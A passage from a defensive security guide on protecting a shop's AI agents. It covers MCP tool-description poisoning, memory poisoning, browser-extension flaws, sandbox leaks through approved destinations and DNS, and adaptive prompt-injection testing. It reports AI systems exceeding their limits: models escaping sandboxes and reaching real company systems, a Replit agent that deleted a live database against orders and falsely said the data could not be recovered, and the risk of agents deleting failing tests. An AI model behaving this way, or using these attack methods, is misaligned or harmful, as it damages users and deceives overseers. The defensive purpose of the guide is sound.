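
### Tools from other companies

So far the shop has written its own tools. Many companies also connect ready-made ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. A supplier offers tools through an MCP server. The application gets a list of tools from the server and adds their names and descriptions to the model's context. When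 the model chooses a tool, the application sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context.

A tool description is therefore text from outside the company that the model reads before it acts. A dishonest supplier can put instructions in it, and even an honest supplier's description can mislead the model. The six agencies warn that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

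*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration with the messaging service WhatsApp. Researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it. After its second use, it switched to a description with instructions that made the assistant hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The trusted server worked normally throughout, and the user was not notified of the change.

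Approval at installation gave no protection because the tool changed afterwards. The NSA says that a server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. A company can prevent the WhatsApp trick by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved description and blocking the tool if the fingerprint changes. This won't detect changes to the code behind the tool if the description stays the same. For sensitive data, the NSA prefers that the company run its own copy of the server, which the company can then keep on a fixed version. Keeping tools from different suppliers in separate sessions would also help, since the malicious server needed the trusted one to reach the messages.

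Having a model vet tool descriptions is not enough. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by what their descriptions say they do, then simulated rules that blocked one kind of action at a time. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, or 11% when it sent uncertain cases to a person. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not ones written to deceive.

Some MCP systems find tools by name in public registries, and the NSA reports that attackers could get these systems to use malicious code by giving it a matching name. The company should specify the exact source and version of every package instead of letting the system search for one.

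Pinning a tool to a fixed version also keeps its old flaws in place. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted messages without verifying them, so an attacker could use a crafted message to run code remotely. Version 0.14.1 corrected the flaw (CVE-2025-49596), but a team that had pinned an earlier version would have stayed vulnerable until someone changed the version number. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP tool, with its version and known flaws, so that someone can find the affected copies when a warning appears.

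The protocol leaves most other protections to whoever implements it. Authorisation is optional, and the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire. The shop has only a handful of tools and can call its payment company directly from its own code, so it has little need for MCP at launch. If the shop later adds a courier's tracking tool, its code can send only the parcel number and accept only a date and one of a few fixed statuses. An instruction hidden in the courier's reply would then never reach the model.

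### Attacks on the bill

An attacker can also cost the shop money without getting a refund, by making the assistant do a lot of expensive work. Model suppliers usually charge by the token, and an agent uses more tokens than its number of steps suggests because it sends the whole context again on every run. If the context starts with $c$ tokens and each run adds $a$ more, the input for $n$ runs is

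$$T = nc + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of runs. The table assumes a starting context of 4,000 tokens, 1,000 more for each run, and a price of £1 per million input tokens. It excludes output and the discounts some suppliers give for repeated text.

| Conversation | Runs | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle refund | 3 | 15,000 | 1.5p |
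| A loop that stops at 20 runs | 20 | 270,000 | 27p |
| The same loop after the customer pastes in 200,000 tokens | 20 | 4,270,000 | £4.27 |
| A loop of 300 runs | 300 | 46,050,000 | £46.05 |

The longest loop takes 100 times as many runs as the kettle refund but about 3,000 times as many tokens. If 1% of the shop's conversations looped this long, the number of runs would roughly double, as estimated earlier, but the monthly input bill would rise from £450 to about £14,300.

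Counting requests does not catch this, because each of these conversations can start with one message. With a limit of ten requests a day, a single customer could still spend £460 in a day, more than the normal bill for a month. Counting runs helps much more, but a long pasted text can get around that too, as the third row shows. A token count also leaves out the cost of paid calls to other services. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security recommends time limits and a cap on how many tasks run at once, in addition to the budgets and circuit breakers already mentioned.

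The shop should therefore set a token budget for each conversation and check it before every run. At the rates above, 100,000 tokens are enough for 11 runs, nearly four times what the kettle refund needs. When a conversation reaches its budget, the assistant stops and passes the customer to staff. An account that had ten such conversations a day would cost the shop £1 a day.

Someone with a thousand accounts could still spend £1,000 a day, so the whole system needs a daily budget as well. If the assistant switched off when that budget ran out, the same attacker could shut it down for everyone. The shop could instead fall back to an ordinary search of its help pages, which costs almost nothing. Limits per account can also miss the attacker, because a planted ticket can start loops in other customers' conversations, and the logs will then record the cost against those customers. When several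 unrelated accounts reach their budgets on the same day, staff should check which retrieved passages those conversations had in common.

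## Securing agents that browse, remember and run code

A token budget limits the cost of a long loop, but an agent can do serious damage in a few steps within that budget. The shop's support assistant can't browse the web or run code, but suppose the developers use a coding agent to maintain its software, and an employee uses a browser agent to claim compensation from couriers for broken parcels. The managers also want the support assistant to remember customers between conversations.

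### What the loop adds

If planted text deceives an agent's model at step 2, that text may still be in the context at step 40, along with everything the model has written because of it. Even a blocked attack can get through later. In a banking example from Fei and colleagues, Progent blocks a payment that a planted transaction record requested. A later summary of the conversation then lists the payment as unfinished work, and the rules Progent derives from that summary allow it.

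A loop also lets an agent combine actions that are harmless separately. The coding agent may need to read a settings file that contains a database password and to publish code to a public repository. If it reads the file and then publishes code, it can publish the password too. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 6,840 ordered triples, so writing a rule for each is impractical. Information-flow labels can catch this case because the password keeps its label when the agent passes it to the second tool. A simpler solution is to keep the password where the agent can't read it.

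Long runs also produce more text than anyone reads. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest incident then known dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It later found another incident, from January. The final search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

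The shop has far fewer records but a similar problem. If staff read a random 1% of conversations, or 300 a month, at two minutes each, they spend ten hours a month reading. If one conversation that month contains a leak, they have a 1% chance of reading it. Random samples are good for finding common faults, but to find rare ones the shop needs code that flags unusual actions, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server.

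Those alerts should depend on what the agent did, not on how it explained its actions. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious incident. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no one was being harmed.

### Browsing with the user's logins

A browser agent reads and clicks on pages in the user's own browser, so it can use every account the user has logged in to. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent weakens that separation because it can read a hostile page in one tab and then act in the user's email in the next. When Anthropic launched a browser extension of this kind, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, repeated his prediction that such an extension "cannot be built safely". Anthropic's extension had separate permissions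 for each site and asked for confirmation before risky actions, but Willison doubted that users could judge the risks well enough for those controls to work.

In July 2026 the security company Manifold described a way to misuse the extension that didn't require a hostile web page. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed the flaw. The extension has nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. It starts a task when someone clicks a particular button on Claude's website. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check. Another extension able to run a script on Claude's website could therefore start a task by creating the button and clicking it.

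By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. It also found that the extension's side panel would skip every permission check if a certain setting appeared in the panel's address. Only the extension could create that address, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to exploit this one.

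Researchers had found related flaws before. An attack called ShadowPrompt let any website send prompts to the Claude extension. The security company Koi, which found the flaw, explains that the extension trusted every part of Claude's website, including a section that hosted another company's code for telling people from bots. An old version of that code was still online and had a security flaw. Anthropic has since fixed the problem. In April 2026 LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, in which a script from another extension could send Claude any prompt. The Claude extension checked which site a message came from but not which script had sent it.

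Anthropic responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. This was an improvement, but the extension still couldn't reliably tell a user's request from a script's, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026).

Manifold reported its two findings on May 21, and Anthropic closed both reports. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and remained "open pending a complete fix". It classified the address setting as informative because only the extension uses it, for tasks the user has already asked it to run unattended. The relevant code was unchanged eight releases later, and Anthropic had published no response by July 14.

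Anthropic's argument about the address setting is reasonable as long as no second flaw exists. Its slowness to fix the forged click is harder to defend, since Manifold says one line of code would reject such clicks. The danger is limited because the victim must have installed a hostile extension, and one with permission to read every site could take email directly from an open Gmail page without the flaw. The flaw is most useful to an extension that can reach only Claude's website.

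Manifold reproduced both flaws with three different Claude models, so a more resistant model wouldn't have helped. The employee who files courier claims should use a separate browser profile with no other extensions, logged in only to the courier's site. A hostile page could still cause false claims, but it couldn't reach the employee's email or the shop's administration pages. This is more dependable than an approval box, because people readily approve familiar prompts. A company that builds its own browser agent should check who made each click, enforce a list of permitted sites in code and start every session in the mode that asks before acting.

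### Memory that lasts

An agent with long-term memory saves notes in one session and reads them in later ones. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, but with memory poisoning, an attacker who gets the agent to save the text once can affect later sessions too.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes four ways that text gets into an agent's memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or save whatever seems to fit a general rule such as "keep relevant information". It may also save a summary when its context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker can exploit the summaries by making a document long enough to fill the context while the hostile text is still in it. Procedures are riskier in agents that refine them after each use, because the agent treats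 every step that ran without an error as a success and builds on it.

The researchers built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Each attack placed text in something the agent read during an ordinary task, such as an email or a file. The researchers checked whether the agent saved the attacker's message to memory, then asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the saved message affected the result. The table shows the share of attacks that reached memory and the share that completed both steps. The second share is the product of the study's two rates.

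| What the planted text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later followed | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Tells it to do so once the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Presents a false fact as ordinary information | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
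| Describes an invented past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Adds a harmful step to a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

On average, about 5% of attacks completed both steps on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around the model. HERMES saves information more freely and summarises its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memory into the developers' instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

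The study's figures are more useful for comparing the two designs than for predicting how often an attack would succeed on another system. Other models may behave differently, and for email, web and Slack tasks the researchers put the hostile text directly into the context, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

Filters made for prompt injection caught only some of the memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks that contained tell-tale wording or repetition but only 42.5% of those disguised as ordinary facts or records. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of disguised attacks from 18% to 47%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

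Dash and colleagues therefore recommend narrow rules for what the agent may save, a record of where each entry came from, summaries that keep trusted and untrusted text apart, and checks on memory after each change. They didn't test these as defences. The comparison between the two agents supports narrow rules for saving, though the agents also differ in other ways.

The shop can go further because its assistant has little to remember. It could store a customer's preferred language and contact method, and the products they own. The shop's code would accept only values from fixed lists, take the products from the order database and save everything under the logged-in customer's number. A planted ticket could then change a customer's preferred language but couldn't save a false returns policy. The customer should be able to see and delete the entries.

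The shop should not give all customers one shared memory, even for useful things like repair tips. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks, including MINJA, for assuming that the attacker could access the memory or the agent directly. For a personal assistant, that usually requires the owner's password. But anyone with a customer account can talk to the shop's assistant, so a shared memory would let one customer plant notes that affect all the others. Dash and colleagues leave shared memory out of their study, so its figures don't cover this risk.

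The evidence on attacks that last beyond one session is recent. Chu found no benchmark for them among papers published up to April 2026. Dash and colleagues published one in June, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed in November.

### Running code and working in repositories

A coding agent reads a project's repository of code and documents, then edits files and runs commands. Anyone who can contribute to the repository, or to the libraries it uses, can write text that the agent may read. Comments, bug reports and error messages can all contain instructions. The agent may also run hostile code without following any such instructions, because tests and installation scripts are programs that other people wrote.

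Without a sandbox, that code usually runs with the developer's access. A developer's computer may hold passwords for the live database, keys for cloud services and the source code of unrelated projects. The Hacker News reports that a hostile repository could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leak the developer's Anthropic API keys, which let the holder use the service at the developer's expense.

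The shop's coding agent could install a malicious package from a public software library. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, a model uploaded such a package to the public library where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model then used. The shop's agent should install only packages and versions that a developer has approved, from a copy of the library that the shop controls.

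Many coding agents also have a form of memory that is easy to overlook, a file of project instructions that they read at the start of each session. Fei and colleagues point out that if the agent can edit this file, text it saves there can return in the next session as a user message. An attacker who deceives the agent in one session could therefore give it instructions in all later ones. The developers should make the file read-only for the agent and review changes to it as carefully as changes to the refund code.

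The agent should work on its own copy of the repository, and a person should review its proposed changes before they reach the live system. This protects the live system from a bad edit, but it doesn't stop commands the agent runs while preparing the edit, so those commands should run in a sandbox.

### A sandbox, layer by layer

A sandbox limits the files, processes, network destinations and credentials that code can use. Each limit stops different things, and leaving one out can make the others ineffective. For example, code that can't read other projects could still send the current one to an attacker if it had unrestricted internet access.

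| Layer | Rule for the shop's coding agent | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Provide a copy of one project, with the instruction file read-only | Reading private keys or damaging other projects | Harmful edits inside the copy |
| Processes | Run in a separate virtual machine without administrator rights, and delete it afterwards | Interfering with other programs or leaving one running after the task | An escape through an unknown flaw in the virtual machine |
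| Network destinations | Block everything except a short list | Sending data to an attacker's server or downloading more hostile code | A leak through a permitted destination |
| Credentials | Keep keys outside, and have another program add them to approved requests | Stealing a key for later use | Misusing the key's permissions during the task |

The credentials layer uses a proxy, a program that passes requests between the sandbox and the outside world. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. Hostile code inside the sandbox can't copy the key because the key never enters the sandbox. That code can still send requests through the proxy, so the key should have narrow permissions.

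### How a permitted destination leaks data

A list of approved network destinations works well against an attacker who has only a private server, but less well against one who can use an approved service. Suppose the shop allows its agent to reach a popular code-hosting site so that it can download libraries. Planted text could contain the password to the attacker's account on that site and instructions to upload the shop's code there. The firewall would allow the upload because the site's address is approved.

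The same thing can happen with a model supplier's API if it lets customers store files. Approved services may also forward requests elsewhere, as the Microsoft Teams service and Bing did in the Copilot attacks. Even a blocked connection can leak a small amount of data. Before connecting to a site, a computer sends the site's name to a name server to get its numerical address. If hostile code puts a password in a name under the attacker's domain, the lookup can carry the password to the attacker's name server before the firewall blocks the connection.

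The proxy can close most of these routes. It should allow downloads but refuse uploads unless the agent needs them. It should replace any login details in a request with the shop's own, so that the agent can't use an attacker's account. It should also resolve only approved domain names. With a local copy of the approved libraries, the agent doesn't need to reach the code-hosting site.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities. By default, the sandbox has no internet access except a connection to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic wrote these rules after admitting that it had relied largely on one layer of security, the environment's configuration, which had failed.

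A simple script can verify the sandbox before each task. From inside the sandbox, it tries to open an outside website, read a file from another project and find a key. If any attempt succeeds, the task doesn't start. This would catch an accidental opening like the one in Anthropic's incidents, but it can't detect an unknown flaw. OpenAI has disclosed that its models used such a flaw to escape a sealed sandbox. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability during outside testing to read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident. The shop should therefore keep the coding agent's sandbox on a machine that holds no customer data.

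### Messages between agents

Companies sometimes divide work among several agents. The shop might have its support assistant pass cases of damaged parcels to the agent that files courier claims. The claims agent would then read text from the support assistant, which has read text from customers.

Chu describes how one compromised agent in a company's system can spread malicious instructions to the others because they trust its messages. There is less research on this than on attacks against single agents. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and how quickly the attack took effect. Only 6.3% of the entries concerned slow-acting threats involving cooperation between agents, outside suppliers or governance. One person did the sorting, so the exact share is uncertain.

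A simple model shows when such an attack spreads. If each deceived agent sends messages to $m$ others, and each recipient follows the hostile text with probability $q$, the average number of newly deceived agents is

$$R = mq$$

With five recipients and a 10% chance for each, $R$ is 0.5, and an attack that starts with one agent reaches two on average, including the first. With a 30% chance, $R$ is 1.5, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of agents. This calculation assumes that recipients respond independently, which is optimistic when all the agents run on the same underlying model, because text that has deceived one is more likely than usual to deceive the next. Reducing the number of agents that can contact each other is therefore safer than relying on a low $q$.

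The shop can also keep free text out of the messages, as it would with a courier's tracking replies. The support assistant needs to send only an order number, a parcel number and a damage type from a short fixed list, and the claims agent can look up everything else. If the courier needs a description of the damage, the claims agent can attach the customer's text to the form as a file without reading it.

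Each request should also carry the customer's identity and permissions. Otherwise the claims agent becomes another confused deputy, acting on any request from the support assistant because it came from inside the company. The shop's code should check that the parcel belongs to that customer, just as it does for refunds, and refuse a second claim for the same parcel. Refusing duplicate claims also stops two agents from passing one request back and forth indefinitely.

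### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming tools company. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database and then wrongly wrote that it couldn't undo the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

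Nobody had attacked the system. The agent had permission to delete the database, and only an instruction in ordinary language protected the data. A less persistent user might also have believed the agent's false statement about recovery and given up, so people should check the logs and backups themselves after an accident.

Newer models seem less likely to exceed their limits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could find credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

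That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still high for an agent that a company uses every day. If such opportunities were independent, 22 of them would give an even chance of at least one misuse. A well-built sandbox should offer far fewer opportunities than the test did. The real rate may also differ because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The shop can avoid relying on the figure by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.

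The wording of a task can make this kind of harm more likely. In Anthropic's exercises, the instructions incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic suggests that this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now recommends telling a model what it should not access instead of claiming that access is impossible, and confirming that each task has a solution, because agents often try other approaches when the intended one is unavailable.

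The shop's agents will regularly meet tasks they can't complete, such as a claim for a parcel that the courier has no record of, so they need an acceptable way to stop. The support assistant should be able to pass the conversation to staff, and the coding agent should be able to report that a test still fails. The developers shouldn't demand that every run end with a passing test, because the agent may delete the failing test to comply.

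### Controls that work against attacks and accidents

A coding agent may delete a database because of hostile text, a mistaken assumption or a badly worded request. Mostly the same controls limit the damage in each case, so a team can build them without knowing which cause is most likely.

| Control | How it helps against an attack | How it helps against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Hostile code in a test finds invented customers and no live passwords | A mistaken deletion removes only test data |
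| Backups that the agent can't change | An attacker can't destroy the data and its copies through the agent | Staff can restore what the agent deleted |
| Reversible actions | Staff can undo a planted instruction's effects | Staff can undo a misunderstanding |
| Limits on steps and time | A deceived agent has less time to explore | An agent that is stuck stops before trying something drastic |

Test and live systems need different credentials as well as different databases. If the test system's settings contain the live password, a single command can still reach the live data. Test data should also be invented, because using a copy of the real orders would protect the originals from deletion but would not protect customers from a leak.

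The shop can make deletion reversible by having the delete tool mark a record as deleted and hide it. A separate program, which the agent can't control, removes the record later. Sending an email or revealing a password can't be undone. The shop can delay an email for a few minutes so that staff can cancel it, but this helps only if an alert reaches them in time. Replacing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't recover data already taken.

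Different jobs need different time limits. A support conversation that runs for ten minutes without the customer typing anything is probably stuck, while a coding task may reasonably take hours. A two-hour limit would have cut short every run in Anthropic's four incidents, though a model can do plenty of harm in two hours. For long tasks, developers can require the agent to stop at fixed points and save its work, then let it continue only after ordinary code has checked that it stayed within its limits.

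How much the shop can recover also depends on how often it makes backups and how long it keeps them. If it makes one every hour and notices a deletion immediately, it loses at most about an hour of new orders. If it keeps backups for 30 days but notices a slow corruption of its records after three months, every remaining copy contains the damage. The shop should therefore keep some copies for longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed, perhaps one from each month for a year, and practise restoring them.

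## Testing against adaptive attackers, releasing in stages and responding

So far the shop has chosen its controls based on what each one should stop. Before launch, it has to test whether they work in the finished system and decide which results are good enough to go ahead. It also has to prepare for attacks that get through.

### Turning each path into a test

The team wrote each attack path as a sentence stating who does what. Testers turn each sentence into a test by specifying a starting state, the attacker's text, an ordinary request and a forbidden outcome. For the planted ticket, they put the ticket in a copy of the collection, have an invented customer ask about a cracked kettle, and check whether that customer's details leave the system.

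Code should check whether an attack succeeded by looking at what changed, because the model's reply is unreliable. A model can write that it sent an email without calling the email tool, or send one without mentioning it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the AgentDojo benchmark, where an attack counts as successful only if it changes the simulated environment.

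| Path | Set-up | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Reading someone else's order | One invented customer asks for another's order | The order service returns it |
| Sending details to an outside address | A planted ticket, and a customer who asks about kettles | Any email or web request goes to an unapproved address |
| Repeating a stranger's details | A private ticket with an invented postcode | The postcode enters another customer's context |
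| Giving a false support number | A repair note with a wrong number | The reply contains a phone number that isn't on the shop's list |
| Paying an undeserved refund | A false story or a planted ticket | The payment breaks the refund rule |
| Running up the bill | A request that sets off a loop | The conversation goes past its token budget |

The second test checks the destination because an attacker can encode the data so that a search for the customer's postcode misses it.

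Testers should run each try as a whole conversation on a fresh copy of the system, as in the tests that *SecPO* (2026) describes. On a reused copy, a refund left over from one try could cause the refund rule to block the next, and the testers would credit the wrong control.

It's also useful to record how far a failed attack got. WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, distinguishes partial progress from reaching the attacker's goal, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026). Suppose the shop's model requests a forbidden email in 40 tries out of 100 and the policy check blocks all 40. No data leaves, but the shop learns that only the policy check stopped those requests.

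Some controls should hold whatever the model does, and developers can test these without the model. A short script replaces the model and makes the worst tool calls it can, such as a refund on a stranger's order, a refund for a negative amount, or two simultaneous refunds. These tests take seconds and cost almost nothing, so developers can run them after every change.

### Starting with known attacks

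The team can then try published attacks. AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work with attackers' goals, and its code checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues count 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with 60 more open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. Its shopping tasks are probably the closest to the shop's work.

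*INFUSE* (2026) has 40 software-engineering tasks and 56 attack scenarios, which would suit the shop's coding agent better than its support assistant. The Gray Swan competition produced a test set of 2,679 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues have published the evaluation kit and some of the attacks on open-weight models, and they offer testing against the full set on request.

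None of these sets contains the shop's refund tool or its help pages, so the team has to adapt the attacks to its own paths. *PIArena* (2026) provides standard connections between attacks, defences and test data, which reduces the programming this takes.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

A good score on a fixed set of attack texts shows that a system resists those particular texts. A filter can get that score by recognising their style, which an attacker can change.

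*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks against ten defences on five models. It keeps the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces their fixed attacks with a search. In each of six rounds, an LLM takes earlier attempts and their scores, proposes reasons the weaker ones failed, and writes a new attack text. The only feedback is how often the new text succeeded. Even this small search raised the attack success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Against DataFilter, another filter, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

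A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked effective. Testers should therefore run every attack both with and without the defence.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with several adaptive ones on two newer models without added defences. The paper's own system, also called AutoPI, can either try every technique in a published catalogue of injection methods or keep rewriting the fixed attack. Climbing the Hill uses an attacking model that its developers trained beforehand. The table shows the share of scenarios that each attack broke at least once.

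| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, 1 try | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue, up to 529 tries | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack, up to 601 tries | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Climbing the Hill, up to 41 tries on Qwen and 100 on Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Against Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack broke four of 97 scenarios and adaptive attack broke six, so the fixed result was nearly right. Against Qwen, the best adaptive attack broke eight times as many scenarios as the fixed one. A team that runs only the fixed attack can't tell whether its result is nearly right or far too low.

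The success rate also doesn't show how many kinds of attack work. Against Qwen, Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's catalogue search, but its successful attacks used 21 of the catalogue's 34 techniques, while AutoPI's used 31. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. If developers trained a filter on those successes, the next test result might be much better even though other techniques still worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. Testers should therefore report the range of techniques as well as the number of tries.

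### Letting people and software adapt

For the adaptive test, the shop should give its attackers a description of every defence and show them the result of each attempt. The protocol Narisetty and colleagues propose for policy checks suggests four things to attack. The shop's attackers could search for wording that gets a forbidden call approved, make a stranger's text carry a trusted label, write a refund story that persuades the staff approver, and look for leaks through side effects such as error messages.

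The shop needs both an automated attacker, which is good at trying many variations, and human testers, who are better at noticing that a delivery note and a refund rule interact badly. This doesn't require a large budget. At the earlier estimate of 1.5p for a kettle conversation, 500 tries on each of the six paths would cost about £45 in input tokens. The attacking model would add to that, and the testers' time will cost far more.

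The ordinary requests in these tests should include vague ones. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user relied on outside text to specify the task. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, and 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A customer who pastes in a courier's letter and writes "please sort this out" is also leaving the document to determine what the agent does.

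Testers should also keep the old attacks, because AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack against weak defences, partly because its rules required text that differed from all its starting examples. People also keep devising new attacks. Reflection AI lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026, so a set of attacks collected at launch will soon be out of date.

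The team should run several hundred ordinary conversations alongside the attacks, with the defences on and off. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. The shop needs to count how many requests are completed, wrongly blocked or passed to staff. Small differences take many conversations to detect. If the assistant completes 90% of 200 test requests, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a true fall of two points could easily go unnoticed.

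### The Progent retest

Policy checks have done better than filters in the few adaptive tests so far. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent's rule-based checks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. Their adaptive attack targeted the LLM that writes Progent's rules. It presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step to try to get the LLM to add permission for it. The table shows average attack success over three runs.

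| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The fall from 25.8% to 4.2% is encouraging, but the 2.6% is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand and didn't optimise it. It did worse than the standard attack, probably because wording mild enough to get past the rule-writing model was also less likely to influence the agent. A better attacker would have noticed this and tried something else. The researchers also didn't test attacks that use only the tools a task already allows, which are the natural way to get around a policy check.

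The workspace tasks contribute nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions even without Progent. Without these tasks, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same tasks and attacks, so the agreement shows only that the experiment is repeatable. A stronger agent might also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions once deceived.

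AutoDojo's test of Progent is somewhat stronger. Its search reached a 7.7% attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 5.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks. Progent was the only one of five apparently strong defences against which the search recovered little success. This result supports using policy checks. But the search ran for only six rounds and had no information about which defence was in place, so nobody has yet tested Progent as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested filters and trained models.

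### What a run without successes supports

Suppose the attackers make $n$ independent tries, each with the same chance $p$ of success. The chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it back to 1%.

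If the shop's search retrieves a planted ticket 30 times a month, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 26% chance of causing at least one leak that month. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is about 3%.

The calculation holds only for attacks like those in the sample. If the testers reword ten basic attacks 30 times each, they may learn little more from the 300 tries than from ten. With no success in ten tries, the upper limit is about 26%. The formula also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who looks for the weakest point instead of drawing attacks at random. For the adaptive test, the shop should describe what happened, for example that four people who knew the defences made 3,000 tries over two weeks and none got data out.

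### Release conditions

Some failures should block the release even if they happen only once. If the order service returns a stranger's order in one test out of 10,000, the developers should find and fix the bug before launch. Other failures are unavoidable with a language model, so the shop has to decide how many it can tolerate. The figures below are starting points that the shop should adjust to its own costs.

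| Must never fail | Must stay within a limit |
|---|---|
| A customer can reach only their own orders and permitted passages | The assistant completes at least 85% of ordinary test requests |
| Every refund follows the refund rule | The controls wrongly block fewer than 1% of ordinary requests |
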